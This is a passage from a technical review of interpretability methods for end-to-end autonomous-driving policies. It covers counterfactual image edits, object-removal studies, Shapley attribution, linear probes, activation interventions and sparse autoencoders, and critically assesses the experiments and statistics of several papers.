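The driving model in these experiments was a classifier that took one image and output either "move forward" or "stop or slow down", without planning a trajectory. Over 99.5% of searches flipped the decision, both for this classifier and for four portrait classifiers. Some edits changed traffic lights or the brake lights of the car ahead. But red or green gleams on building fronts could also flip the driving decision, which suggests that the classifier had learned to respond to coloured light regardless of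 its source.

To test the method, Jacob and colleagues trained three classifiers to judge whether a person in a portrait was young, one using only the top of the picture, one only the middle and one only the bottom. As expected, the method changed mainly hair for the top classifier, facial wrinkles for the middle one, and facial hair and the neck for the bottom one. Few explanation methods for driving have passed a test in which the right answer was known beforehand, though this test used portraits rather than driving scenes.

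*OCTET* (Zemni, Chen and colleagues, 2023) extended the approach to individual objects. According to *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous Driving* (2021), the search can also adjust where objects are. *SAFE* (2023) uses saliency maps to guide the generator towards influential parts of the image. It scores better than earlier methods on the size of the edits and on whether they flip the decision. However, if the saliency map misses a cue, the search may miss it too.

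Zemni and colleagues also tested whether counterfactuals help people understand a model. They planted a flaw in a classifier that decided whether the car could turn right, so that obstacles on either side of the road influenced the decision. Slides from their employer, Valeo (2025), report results for two groups of 20 people. The group without explanations predicted the classifier's decision correctly in 52% of cases, about the rate expected from guessing, and nobody found the flaw. The group shown counterfactuals was right in 70% of cases, and 65% of its members found the flaw. This is direct evidence that the method helps with debugging, though the groups were small and the study compared counterfactuals with no explanation rather than with a saliency map.

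A planner has no single decision to flip, so the engineer must define one, such as whether the planned trajectory crosses the stop line. Defining a flip is easier for a trajectory scorer, because it can mean that a different candidate ranks first.

### Removing 3,062 objects from 210 scenes

Panda and colleagues applied object removal to a much larger model, Alpamayo 1, a VLA from NVIDIA that plans trajectories. They took the front-camera frame with the most detected objects from each scene in nuScenes, a dataset of drives recorded in Boston and Singapore. After cleaning, they kept 210 frames with between 6 and 32 objects each. A detector (YOLOv8) found the objects, a segmentation model (SAM2) outlined them, and Google's Gemini filled the area each removed object left. The resulting dataset, Counter-nuScenes, contains 3,062 edited images, each with one object removed. They ran Alpamayo 1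 on all of these images with three random seeds.

| Class | Objects removed | Mean AD (m) | Middle half of AD values (m) | Mean FD (m) | Share ranking first in their scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bus | 47 | 0.663 | 0.085–0.763 | 1.889 | 19.1% |
| Fire hydrant | 17 | 0.540 | 0.117–1.003 | 1.454 | 0% |
| Truck | 183 | 0.505 | 0.089–0.703 | 1.419 | 16.4% |
| Traffic light | 531 | 0.482 | 0.071–0.624 | 1.399 | 7.7% |
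| Person | 604 | 0.458 | 0.059–0.643 | 1.318 | 7.9% |
| Bicycle | 28 | 0.399 | 0.059–0.565 | 1.022 | 3.6% |
| Car | 1,566 | 0.348 | 0.054–0.393 | 0.984 | 5.0% |
| Umbrella | 20 | 0.284 | 0.029–0.316 | 0.759 | 0% |

Most removals changed the trajectory little, but a few changed it a lot. The largest effect of removing a car was 7.8 metres. Buses and trucks had larger effects on average than cars, and traffic lights had large effects for their size. For the 119 lights whose colour the team could determine, removing a red light moved the trajectory by 0.758 metres on average, compared with 0.229 metres for a green one. This is the most convincing result in the study because it compares objects of the same kind and probably similar size, and because a sensible driver would also respond more to a red light than to a green one.

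The differences between classes are harder to interpret because objects with larger masks tended to have larger effects (rank correlation 0.22). The top-ranked object in a scene averaged 38,706 pixels, against 13,932 for the second. A bus may matter because of how it drives, or because removing it replaces a large part of the image. With 210 scenes and 3,062 objects, a random ranking would put about 6.9% of objects first, so people and traffic lights ranked first only slightly more often than chance. Panda and colleagues state that objects in the car's path had the most influence and that lateral position predicts the effect, but they give no figures by position.

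Some rankings look wrong. In one scene, a tennis racket had the largest effect. In others, a pedestrian who had already crossed outranked one stepping into the car's path, and a ball-shaped roadside fixture outranked a person crossing the road. The team describes such cases as typical. They found that 49.3% of removals brought the best planned trajectory closer to the one the human drove. They infer that the model takes in the scene as a whole, but random disturbances would also bring the trajectory closer about half the time.

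The same caution applies to their finding that one object usually stands out. On average, the largest effect in a scene was 2.43 standard deviations above the scene's mean. For comparison, the largest of 15 random values from an exponential distribution, which has a similarly long tail, is about 2.3 standard deviations above the mean.

The team then compared activations for the original and edited images to find where in the model each removal changed them. Alamayo 1 passes the image through a vision encoder, then a 36-layer language model, and then a "trajectory expert" that produces the path. They measured the difference as one minus the cosine similarity of two activation vectors, which is zero if the vectors point in the same direction. In the language model, the difference stayed flat up to layer 15 and then grew. At the positions of the removed object, it reached about 0.06 for buses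 and 0.02 for trucks but stayed near zero for cars and bicycles.

The reported differences in the vision encoder are around $-10^{-7}$, about the size of a rounding error in 32-bit arithmetic. One minus a cosine cannot be negative, but Panda and colleagues take the negative sign to mean that the filled region is more self-consistent than the original. The encoder's output must have changed somewhere, because the language model receives the image only through it. These figures are therefore more likely a measurement fault than a finding about the model.

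To relate the internal changes to the output, the team split the removals at the median activation change at the last position before the trajectory expert, and at the median change in the error of the best planned trajectory.

| | Small change in trajectory error | Large change in trajectory error |
|---|---|---|
| **Small change before the expert** | 33.1% | 16.9% |
| **Large change before the expert** | 16.9% | 33.0% |

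If the two quantities were unrelated, each cell would hold 25%, and the actual percentages show only a weak link. Panda and colleagues argue that in the top right cell, the object's influence bypasses the position they measured. This is possible because information could reach the expert from other positions, but chance variation in the sampled trajectories would also put cases in that cell. The team acknowledges that comparing activations cannot identify which internal computations caused the difference in output.

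### When either of two causes is enough

Removing one object at a time can miss redundant causes, as in the earlier braking rule $b = \min(1, r + s)$ for a red light $r$ and a stopped car $s$:

| Scene | Braking |
|---|---|
| Red light and stopped car | 1 |
| Stopped car only | 1 |
| Red light only | 1 |
| Neither | 0 |

Removing either cue alone has no effect, but removing both reduces the braking from 1 to 0. An object with no measured effect in Counter-nuScenes may therefore still be a reason for the planned trajectory. Panda and colleagues recognise this problem and mention a scene with a person on the crosswalk and two red signals, but they removed only one object at a time.

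Joint removal reveals the influence but doesn't divide it between the causes. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint result, does. It adds the objects to an empty scene one at a time, records how much each changes the output, and averages over all possible orders. If $v(A)$ is the output when only the objects in $A$ are present, and $n$ is the number of objects, then

$$\phi_i = \sum_{A \not\ni i} \frac{|A|!\,(n-|A|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(A \cup \{i\}) - v(A)\big].$$

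Adding the red light first raises the braking from 0 to 1, while adding it after the stopped car changes nothing, so its value is the average, 0.5. By symmetry, the stopped car also gets 0.5. Integrated gradients gave the same result for this rule.

The four outputs in the table are still more informative than the two values. A policy that brakes only if both cues are present, $b = r \times s$, also gives each cue 0.5, but it would drive through a red light on an empty road. A policy that brakes half as hard for one cue as for both gives each cue 0.5 too.

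The main obstacle is the number of edited scenes required. Exact Shapley values for 15 objects require $2^{15} = 32{,}768$ versions of one scene, about ten times as many images as Counter-nuScenes contains. Testing all pairs takes only 105 edits, but this misses causes that involve three objects together. An engineer can reduce the number of edits by first grouping objects that call for the same action, such as all the red signals at a junction.

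Jacob and colleagues found a counterfactual for their classifier that turned the light green and also switched off the brake lights of a stopped car, so they repeated the search with only the traffic light free to change. Changing the light alone flipped the decision to "move forward", even though the stopped car still blocked the way. Under the rule above, the car alone would have kept the brakes on. In that scene, a blocked lane was not enough to produce a decision to stop, which is a dangerous fault.

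To catch the shortcut "brake when stationary", the engineer has to edit the ego status as well as the image.

### What else the edit changes

Removing an object from an image may leave slightly unnatural texture in the filled region, and the policy may respond to that texture. Panda and colleagues chose photorealistic inpainting to avoid this, but they did not check whether it worked. One check is to mask an empty patch of road, fill it in the same way, and rerun the policy. If filling bus-sized patches of empty road changes the trajectory as much as removing buses does, the effect comes from the editing.

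Wen, Madinei and Eckstein (2026), in *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description*, used stricter controls when they removed objects from everyday photographs to see how models' descriptions changed. Fourteen people checked that the objects were gone, and the team discarded masks covering more than 30% of the image because the generator tends to invent content when filling areas that large. Models and people described the same edited photographs, and the models' descriptions depended more on the size of the removed object. This suggests that the size effect in Counter-nuScenes is not purely an artefact, although describing a photograph is a different task from driving.

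Traces of the object can also remain outside the mask. After an engineer removes a braking car, its shadow and the glow of its brake lights may remain on the wet road. If the policy keeps braking because of the glow, the engineer will wrongly conclude that the car had no influence. *BeyondMasks* (Ekin, Sanli and colleagues, 2026) measured this problem on 180 pairs of general videos, filmed or generated with and without an object. A vision-language model scored how well each removal tool had erased the object and, separately, its physical effects. For objects that emit light, the six best tools averaged 3.55 for the object but 2.25 for its light. For objects that cast shadows, they averaged 3.50 for the object and 2.52 for its shadow. The tool whose output matched the true background most closely on two pixel measures left more of these traces than several others.

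Enlarging the mask to include the object's shadow and glow helps, but it changes more of the image. A simulator avoids the problem if it re-renders the scene without the object, since the object's shadows and reflections then disappear too. For planners that receive a list of objects instead of images, the engineer just deletes the object's entry.

Current policies usually take input from several cameras and successive frames, so the same object appears in multiple images. Removing a pedestrian from only one of them makes the inputs inconsistent. Panda and colleagues avoided this by blanking all cameras except the front one and supplying a single still image. However, the model then lacks most of its camera views and any visible motion, so it may rely on each object differently than in normal driving. Editing every camera and frame consistently would be more realistic but would take far more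 work.

A policy that samples its trajectories can produce different ones for the same image. If single samples have a standard deviation of 1 metre along one axis, the mean of eight samples has a standard deviation of about 0.35 metres, and the difference between two such means has a standard deviation of 0.5 metres. That would be larger than the average effect in Counter-nuScenes, about 0.41 metres over all objects. The control is to rerun the unedited image with fresh seeds, compute AD between those runs, and attribute to the object only the AD above that baseline.

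Panda and colleagues report no such baseline, but they did compare rankings across their three seeds. Only 39.7% of the objects ranked in the top three stayed there, and 5.7% of all objects kept their exact rank. They conclude that the model rarely relies on a single object. However, random variation in the sampled trajectories could produce the same instability even if the model relied on one object throughout.

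## Probing what a policy's activations encode

Panda and colleagues could see which layers' activations changed when they removed an object, but not what those activations represented. A linear probe tests whether activations encode particular information, such as whether a vehicle is close ahead. An engineer trains the probe, a linear classifier or regressor, to predict that information from the activations of an already trained policy.

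### Building a probe

1. Freeze the policy, so that training the probe cannot change it.
2. Choose a layer, run the policy on many drives, and store the layer's activations $h_n$ for every frame $n$.
3. Choose a quantity $y_n$ whose true value is known for every frame, from a simulator or from labels.
4. Fit weights $w$ and a constant $b$ so that $w^\top h_n + b$ predicts $y_n$.
5. Measure the predictions on drives that played no part in the fitting.

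For a continuous quantity such as a distance, the usual fitting method is ridge regression,

$$\min_{w,\,b}\; \sum_n \big(w^\top h_n + b - y_n\big)^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert_2^2 ,$$

where the penalty $\lambda$ keeps the weights small and so limits overfitting. *Early Readability of Trajectory Quality in Diffusion Driving Planners* (2026) uses ridge regression on planners that refine their trajectories in steps, to predict from an early step how good each finished trajectory will be. For a yes-or-no quantity, the probe converts $w^\top h_n + b$ into a probability, and for several classes it has one set of weights per class.

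Researchers keep the probe simple because a deep network could find pedestrians in the raw pixels, so its success on a policy's activations would show little about the policy. A linear probe can only weight the activations and add them up. If it succeeds, the policy's own layers have already done most of the processing needed to find pedestrians. Those layers can't have added information, because the activations are computed from the input, so the probe's score measures how accessible they have made the information that was already there.

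### Controls

Suppose a probe for "vehicle close ahead" is correct in 90% of frames. If 88% of the frames have no such vehicle, a probe that always predicts "no" is nearly as accurate. Researchers therefore often report the F1 score, $2PR/(P+R)$, where $P$ is the share of the probe's positive predictions that are correct and $R$ is the share of true cases it detects. A probe that always predicts "no" detects no true cases, so its F1 score is zero.

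Another control is to train the same probe on the policy's raw input. If it scores as well as the probe on the activations, the layers have not made the quantity any easier to read. With camera images, this baseline is easy to beat because no weighted sum of pixels detects cars reliably. An untrained network of the same design is harder to beat, because even random layers combine pixels in ways that help a probe.

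Fitting a probe to random labels shows how much it can memorise. With $d$ activations per frame, a linear classifier can generally fit any labelling of $d + 1$ frames. *Depth-Wise Probing and Pruning of the Planning Token* (Babu, Coors and colleagues, 2026) fitted probes to 2,000 frames with 4,096 activations each. Without regularisation, such a probe could fit random labels on every training frame, so only its score on held-out data is informative.

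The held-out data must come from different drives than the training data. At ten frames a second, a car moving at 36 km/h travels one metre between frames, so consecutive images are almost the same. If one is in the training set and the other in the test set, the probe can succeed by recognising the place. Random labels can expose this too. The engineer tosses a coin for each drive and labels every frame from that drive with the result. A probe that predicts the toss on held-out frames is recognising drives, and its score should fall to 50% once whole drives are held out. Babu and colleagues acknowledge that they split their data by frame, so their probe scores may be too high.

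A probe's high score may also reflect little more than the car's speed and planned path. Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026), in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, tested this on VAD, a camera-based planner, with nuScenes recordings split by scene. They trained a small nonlinear network on 512 of VAD's planning activations to predict whether the planned trajectory would deviate from the human driver's by more than 2 metres on average. Its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random failure above a random success, was 0.868. The same kind of network reached 0.924 using only 24 numbers that describe the ego status, including the route command, and the planned trajectory. Adding the activations to those 24 numbers gave 0.917.

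Because this failure measure depends directly on the planned trajectory, it favours the 24 numbers. Advani and colleagues therefore also predicted contact with the road boundary, which depends on a map that those numbers don't include. The activations scored 0.780, the 24 numbers 0.818, and the two together 0.802. For heading errors above 10 degrees, the route command alone reached 0.795, because such errors mostly happen in turns. On strongly curved paths, all the predictors were close to chance, so a probe can get a good overall score for "failure" by detecting turns.

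### Probes on camera-based encoders

Xiao, Codevilla and colleagues (2020), in *Action-based Representation Learning for Autonomous Driving*, probed image encoders, the parts of driving policies that turn camera images into features. They trained encoders in one CARLA town, fitted linear probes to about 36,000 images from that town, and tested the probes on an hour of driving in another. This is stricter than splitting by drive, because the streets are new too. The probes predicted the car's angle to its lane and whether each of three hazards was within 10 metres: a pedestrian in the lane, a vehicle in the lane, and a red light.

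| Encoder training | Pedestrian (F1 × 100) | Vehicle (F1 × 100) | Red light (F1 × 100) | Angle error in right turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26 | 50 | 42 | 24.7° |
| Classifying everyday photographs | 37 | 75 | 47 | 25.6° |
| Imitating the expert driver | 47 | 81 | 75 | 6.3° |
| Inferring the expert's action from successive frames | 49 | 78 | 70 | 3.8° |

Training on driving made red lights and the lane angle much easier to read from the activations, although the encoder was trained without labels for either. For vehicles, the gain was only 6 points over the encoder trained on photographs, though it was large over the untrained encoder. Pedestrians remained hard to read for every encoder. The encoder that inferred actions scored 73 for red lights after training on 20 hours of expert driving, compared with 59 after 20 hours of random driving.

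Speed may confound the hazard scores. The encoder for imitation also receives the car's speed, and a car near a red light or behind a stopped vehicle is often stationary, so a probe could detect some of these hazards without using the image. Xiao and colleagues' tables include no probe on speed alone, which would have shown how much speed contributes to the scores.

### Predicting where other vehicles will be

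In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked whether policies that drive well also predict the movements of other vehicles. They studied a policy trained by behaviour cloning (imitation of recorded actions), a policy trained by reinforcement learning, and SMART, a model that predicts the motion of many vehicles at once. None of them receives camera images. Each policy receives the state of its own car, data on up to 127 surrounding vehicles, and the 200 nearest points of the road map. As printed, the paper's table of inputs includes each surrounding vehicle's goal, which no sensor could supply.

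The training scenes came from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, which records traffic as object and map data at ten steps a second. The training sets for the two policies excluded scenes with traffic lights because the simulator could not handle them. Training used 100 to 80,000 scenes for behaviour cloning and 100 to 10,000 for reinforcement learning. With more data, both policies drove better in simulation. The vehicle collision rate fell from 18.3% to 7.3% for behaviour cloning, with no further improvement after 10,000 scenes, and from 9.1% to 2.3% for reinforcement learning.

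Jeon and colleagues divided the area extending 50 metres from the car in each direction into an 8 × 8 grid of cells 12.5 metres wide. The probes predicted which cell a vehicle would occupy 1, 2, 3 or 4 seconds later, with one set for surrounding vehicles and another for the policy's own car. The table gives the gain in F1, in percentage points, over a probe on the raw input.

| Training scenes | Cloning: others, 1 s | Cloning: others, 4 s | Reinforcement: others, 1 s | Reinforcement: others, 4 s | Cloning: own car, 1 s | Reinforcement: own car, 1 s |
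|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 4.9 | 5.7 | 8.5 | 22.1 |
| 500 | 4.4 | 1.7 | 6.7 | 6.2 | 16.5 | 28.7 |
| 1,000 | 4.7 | 2.3 | 7.3 | 6.8 | 15.0 | 20.0 |
| 5,000 | 6.1 | 1.6 | 6.4 | 5.1 | 16.6 | 14.2 |
| 10,000 | 7.0 | 1.9 | 5.6 | −0.8 | 16.2 | 28.9 |
| 20,000 | 6.0 | 1.4 | – | – | 17.3 | – |
| 40,000 | 5.8 | 1.8 | – | – | 16.7 | – |
| 80,000 | 6.1 | 1.6 | – | – | 17.0 | – |

For behaviour cloning, the one-second gain for other vehicles peaked at 10,000 scenes, about where the collision rate stopped falling. The four-second gain hardly changed with more data. For reinforcement learning, the gain was larger at first and then shrank. Jeon and colleagues write that this gain stayed above behaviour cloning's even at 10,000 scenes, but in their figures it was lower at 1, 3 and 4 seconds.

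Behaviour cloning's F1 for other vehicles stayed below 10%, while its F1 for its own car exceeded 50%. This F1 averages all 64 cells equally, so rarely occupied cells pull it down. As the policies' training data grew, so did the probes', from 235,000 to 140 million samples at the one-second horizon. Some of the early rise may therefore come from better-trained probes, although the raw-input probes had the same advantage.

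The gain in accuracy was largest for easy movements. For behaviour cloning at 80,000 scenes, the gain at one second was 11.5 points for vehicles driving straight, 8.3 for turning vehicles and 5.2 for reversing ones. Other vehicles' futures were easier to read from an early layer, while the car's own position one second ahead was easier to read from a late layer once the policy had trained on at least 5,000 scenes. This is consistent with a network that gradually turns information about traffic into a decision about the car's own movement.

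SMART's gain was similar to that of the largest behaviour-cloning policy at one second and declined less at longer horizons. But the comparison is approximate, because SMART takes more past steps as input and its probe covered only the nearest neighbour of a sampled vehicle.

### Empty roads and near-collisions

Jeon and colleagues removed a random share of the vehicles from 10,000 validation scenes and ran the policies in simulation. When the policy's car was alone, it left the road more often and made less progress towards its goal. If the policies responded to other vehicles only as obstacles, removing them should have made driving easier. The effect was weaker for policies trained on more data. These policies receive a list of objects, so removing vehicles left no inpainting traces that could explain the result.

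The team concludes that the policies partly rely on other vehicles in a spurious way. A policy might, for example, follow surrounding traffic to stay on the road. Alternatively, the empty scene may be too unlike the training data, where a car is rarely alone. The result shows a dependence on other vehicles but doesn't distinguish between these explanations. In one example, the probe for the car's own path stopped pointing to the goal when the car was alone. The team suspects that this collapse explains the poor driving, but in that example the collapse came after a collision, so it can't have caused the collision.

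They then compared the probe's probability $w$ for each grid cell shortly before a simulated collision with its average $a$ over whole episodes, using the relative change $(w - a)/a$. For behaviour cloning, the signal was weak and scattered 4, 3 and 2 seconds before the collision and concentrated near the car only in the last second. The pattern was similar for reinforcement learning, but this result is based on far fewer collisions.

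Whether a car can still avoid a crash one second before impact depends on its speed, though Jeon and colleagues consider one second too late. A car travelling at 36 km/h towards a stationary vehicle is 10 metres away one second before impact, and braking at 8 m/s² would stop it in about 6 metres. At 72 km/h, it is 20 metres away and would need 25 metres to stop.

The analysis also covers only collisions, so it leaves out cases where the policy recognised a dangerous vehicle early and braked in time. In some of the collisions, the other vehicle may have turned into the car's path too late for any model to predict it. To link late recognition to crashes, the analysis would have to include similar encounters that ended safely.

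### When decodable information goes unused

Suppose a layer has two activations, $h_1$, which is high when the vehicle ahead is braking, and $h_2$, which is high when a pedestrian is in the road. If the policy computes its braking from $h_1$ alone, a probe can detect the pedestrian perfectly from $h_2$ even though the car does not brake for pedestrians. More generally, if the output is $u^\top h$ and the probe's weights are $w$, moving the activations by $\alpha w$ changes the output by $\alpha\, u^\top w$, which can be zero however accurate the probe is.

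Babu and colleagues found a gap between what a probe can read and what a planner can use in ORION, a vision-language-action model with six cameras. ORION's language model puts its whole plan into one vector of 4,096 activations, the planning token, and a small planner turns this into a trajectory. The team took the vector after each of the 32 layers, used a linear probe to predict which of six route commands applied, and ran the unchanged planner on the same vector to get a trajectory.

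The probe was right in 97.7% of frames after the first layer, compared with 16.7% by chance. But the planner's average error was lowest, at 2.11 metres, only after the last layer, and after the first layer it was higher than with no layers. A small network trained to translate the first layer's vector into the planner's format reduced the error from 8.51 to 3.47 metres, compared with 2.17 metres for the full model in the same test. Much of the information needed for planning was therefore present after the first layer, but in a form the planner could not use.

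Even at the last layer, the probe result does not show that ORION uses the command encoded in the vector. The planner produces a separate trajectory for each command, and the test uses the true command to select one, so the copy in the vector may not affect the selection.

In *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) probed models that answer questions about images but don't drive. They created CARLA images that differed in only one respect, such as whether a pedestrian was present or which way an object faced. Probes could read an object's presence from the middle of the image encoder through to the last layer, but its orientation was much harder to read, and scores fell quickly as objects got farther away. In some cases the model answered wrongly even though the probe could read the right answer from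 its activations. They call this cognitive failure, and it suggests a fault in how later layers use the information. When a linear probe cannot read the information either, they call it perceptual failure, which suggests a fault in the image encoder or in the layers that pass its output on.

### Correcting a prediction inside the policy

An intervention tests whether the policy uses the information a probe detects. The engineer changes the activations so that the probe gives a different answer, runs the remaining layers, and checks whether the policy's output changes. If it doesn't, the policy may not use that information, or it may have a second copy elsewhere.

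Jeon and colleagues did this with the predicted positions of surrounding vehicles. If $g_o$ is the early-layer activation vector of vehicle $o$, and $w_l^s$ the probe's weights for grid cell $l$ at horizon $s$, they replaced it with

$$g'_o = g_o + \frac{\alpha}{|S|} \sum_{s \in S} w_l^s ,$$

where $S$ is the set of horizons and $\alpha$ the strength of the change. They left the other vehicles' activations alone, ran the later layers, and used the probe for the policy's own car to decode its plan. In some scenes they deliberately changed a prediction, for example by placing another vehicle in the car's path, to see whether the plan adapted. In others they replaced a wrong prediction with the correct one.

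| Model | Plan adapted to a changed prediction | Plan improved after a correction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 28 of 43 | 8 of 16 | 36 of 59 (61%) |
| Reinforcement learning | 32 of 53 | 5 of 5 | 37 of 58 (64%) |
| SMART | 33 of 51 | 7 of 13 | 40 of 64 (63%) |

The behaviour-cloning policy changed its decoded route in 20 of 23 scenes that called for it, but sped up in only 4 of 15. The reinforcement-learning policy changed its route in 12 of 21 scenes and sped up in 11 of 16. These differences suggest that the plan depends on other vehicles in specific ways, which a probe score alone could not have shown. The evidence for the correction is weaker, since it succeeded in only 20 of 34 scenes across all three models.

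The team also tried random target cells. In some examples the plan stayed the same, and in another it became a zigzag. They report no success rate for random targets, so it is unclear how much of the 61 to 64% comes from the content of the new prediction and how much from simply disturbing the activations.

Adding the probe's weights to the activations can also change more than the intended quantity. Suppose one activation is the sum of a vehicle's future position and its speed, and another is the speed alone. The probe finds the position by subtracting the second from the first, so its weights are $(1, -1)$. Adding these weights raises the first activation and lowers the second, which gives the later layers a lower speed as well as a new position. The plan may then change because of the speed.

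Jeon and colleagues measured the effect only in the plan decoded from activations. They report no test in which the car drove with the corrected prediction, so their finding of safer plans does not extend to the driven path. The behaviour-cloning policy outputs only its next action, and a separate probe decodes its plan, so the decoded plan could change while the steering stays the same. Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, came closer to testing behaviour. They measured how changes to internal features affected a single-camera policy's trajectory, though only in an open-loop test. To test the driven path, Jeon and colleagues would have to repeat the correction at every step of a simulated drive and compare the collisions with those after random changes of the same size.

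## Sparse autoencoders and the features behind a trajectory

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that rewrites a policy's activations as a sum of a few features from a learned dictionary. Unlike a linear probe, it needs no labels, so it can find quantities that an engineer didn't think to label. The engineer then has to work out what each feature responds to and how it affects the trajectory.

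### Why one neuron has several meanings

Inspecting a policy's neurons one at a time rarely works. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) reports that in robot policies, almost every activation is non-zero at almost every step, and that no single activation has a meaning a person can name. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction in activation space.

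For example, a layer with two neurons can represent three features with the directions

$$\text{car ahead} = (1,\,0), \quad \text{red light} = (-0.5,\,0.87), \quad \text{left turn} = (-0.5,\,-0.87).$$

The first neuron has the value 1 for a car ahead and −0.5 for either of the other features, so it has no single meaning. The later layers can separate the features if only one occurs at a time. Projecting the activations onto the three directions gives 1 for the feature that is present and −0.5 for the other two, and setting negative values to zero removes those two. With a car ahead and a red light together, the activations are (0.5, 0.87), and the projection for each of these features is 0.5 instead of 1. If all three features occur together, the activations cancel to zero. Superposition therefore works well for features that rarely occur together.

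### Training the dictionary

An SAE tries to recover these directions. Its encoder computes a strength for every feature, keeps the $k$ largest and sets the others to zero. Its decoder adds up the directions $d_i$ of the remaining features, weighted by their strengths:

$$z = \text{ReLU}\big(\text{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x,\;k)\big), \qquad \hat{x} = Dz = \sum_i z_i\, d_i .$$

Here $x$ is the policy's activation vector, $\hat{x}$ its reconstruction, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. If the strengths are 0.9, 0.1, −0.4 and 0.6 and $k = 2$, the result is $z = (0.9, 0, 0, 0.6)$. The policy stays frozen while training minimises the reconstruction loss over $N$ activation vectors,

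$$L_{\text{rec}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{p=1}^{N} \lVert x_p - \hat{x}_p \rVert_2^2 .$$

Some SAEs penalize the sum of the strengths instead of selecting the top $k$. Neither version rewards features for being easy to name. Researchers still expect nameable features because a sum of a few parts can be accurate only if the parts recur across many scenes.

A feature that never reaches the top $k$ receives no training signal, so it stays unused. Motzkus and Bernhard (2026), in *Driving the Wrong Way*, counter this with an extra loss term,

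$$L_{\text{unused}} = -\frac{\lambda}{N} \sum_{p} \sum_{j \in U} e_j(x_p),$$

where $U$ is the set of features that have been inactive for a long time, $e_j(x_p)$ is the strength of feature $j$ for the activation vector $x_p$ before the selection, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the term. Minimising the term raises these strengths until the features make the selection again. Gagvani and colleagues instead train unused features to reproduce whatever part of the activations the active features missed.

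To undo superposition, a dictionary should contain more features than the layer has neurons. The driving studies used smaller ones. Motzkus and Bernhard recommend a layer of moderate width, which they put at 256 activations, and chose a dictionary of 256 features with 64 active at once. Gagvani and colleagues used 384 features for 384 activations, with 24 active at once. If a layer represents more features than it has neurons, some entries in these dictionaries must still mix several meanings.

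### What the reconstruction costs

Motzkus and Bernhard studied two trajectory scorers, GTRS (from *Generalized Trajectory Scoring for End-to-end Multimodal Planning*) and iPad. GTRS has a separate scoring head for each sub-score, whereas iPad refines a set of candidate trajectories in steps and predicts one overall score for each. In both policies they took the activations just before the scoring heads, where every candidate has its own vector. To find out what an SAE's reconstruction loses, they fed it to GTRS's heads in place of the original activations and scored the trajectories GTRS then chose.

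| SAE type | Features | Active at once | Never active | Variance explained | Ego-status score | EPDMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k | 64 | 16 | 7.8% | 96.5% | 0.823 | 0.485 |
| Top-k | 128 | 32 | 8.6% | 98.1% | 0.845 | 0.418 |
| Top-k (chosen) | 256 | 64 | 0% | 99.5% | 0.910 | 0.497 |
| Top-k | 1,024 | 64 | 6.9% | 99.0% | 0.893 | 0.510 |
| Top-k | 1,024 | 128 | 4.5% | 99.2% | 0.903 | 0.552 |
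| Matryoshka | 256 | 64 | 23.8% | 99.0% | 0.882 | 0.494 |
| Matryoshka | 1,024 | 128 | 16% | 99.6% | 0.911 | 0.524 |
| Archetypal | 1,024 | 128 | 16.3% | 87.3% | 0.444 | 0.151 |
| No SAE | – | – | – | – | – | 0.524 |

A Matryoshka SAE must be able to reconstruct the activations from its first few features alone, which pushes general features to the front of the dictionary. In an archetypal SAE, each dictionary direction is a weighted average of real activation vectors. The ego-status score measures how well linear probes can read speed, acceleration and route command from the features, and it is lowered if a probe can also identify the recorded drive.

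Explained variance is a poor predictor of driving performance. The top-k SAE with 128 features reconstructs more of the variance than the one with 64, but lowers EPDMS by more than twice as much. The SAE with 1,024 features and 128 active even raises EPDMS above that of the original policy, although a reconstruction can't contain information that the activations lack. Small errors in the activations can evidently move EPDMS in either direction. This is plausible for a scorer, which picks one of thousands of candidates, many with nearly equal scores.

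Motzkus and Bernhard chose the 256-feature dictionary mainly because it represented the ego status most cleanly among the top-k SAEs. This criterion can be checked against known values, but it doesn't test whether the features separate pedestrians from traffic lights.

An engineer can keep reconstruction errors out of an experiment by applying only the change in the features to the original activations:

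$$x' = x + D(z' - z).$$

If the engineer changes no feature, $z' = z$ and the policy behaves exactly as before. Motzkus and Bernhard passed the full reconstruction to the rest of the policy, so their repaired policy includes both the intended change and the reconstruction error.

### Giving a feature a name

The most direct way to name a feature is to collect the scenes in which it is most active and look for what they share. In one of Motzkus and Bernhard's examples, a feature was most active at left turns with yellow road markings. But the top scenes may not be typical of all those in which a feature is active. If a feature is active in 5% of the 106,360 validation frames used by Gagvani and colleagues, that is about 5,300 frames, and an engineer who looks at the top 50 sees less than 1% of them.

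Clustering collects features that tend to be active in the same scenes, so the engineer can label them together. Motzkus and Bernhard found clusters for intersections and lane markings, for following other road users, and for straight roads. Several features responded to a car ahead and differed in their sensitivity to its distance, type and colour.

A relevance map shows which parts of the image a feature draws on. To make one, the engineer runs layer-wise relevance propagation back from the chosen trajectory's score, sets the relevance of every feature except the one being studied to zero at the SAE, and continues the propagation to the pixels. The method also distinguishes whether a feature is active from how it affects the policy's choice. In a scene where the policy drove straight, the left-turn feature was strongly active, but its relevance to the chosen trajectory was negative.

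Motzkus and Bernhard warn that the maps can mislead. A feature for weather or lighting has no particular location in the image, and a feature for speed has none at all. In GTRS, the convolutional layers also produce high relevance in the middle of the image, regardless of the feature.

Removing whole inputs avoids some of these problems. When Motzkus and Bernhard removed the rear camera from iPad's input, the feature activations did not change, and they found no measurable gradient from the prediction to that camera. They suggest that training on NAVSIM does not require a policy to use the rear view. iPad's design may also be a cause, because it extracts image features around its candidate trajectories, which mostly lie ahead of the car.

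They also suggest that other policies trained on NAVSIM may ignore the rear camera, but there is little evidence of this. GTRS's scorer receives only front and front-side views, so it has no rear view to ignore. *Driving on Registers* shows one scene in which another NAVSIM scorer attends mainly to the rear camera while the car crosses an intersection. Attention alone doesn't prove that the rear camera influences the scores, but it is reason enough to test each policy separately.

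### From a feature to a score

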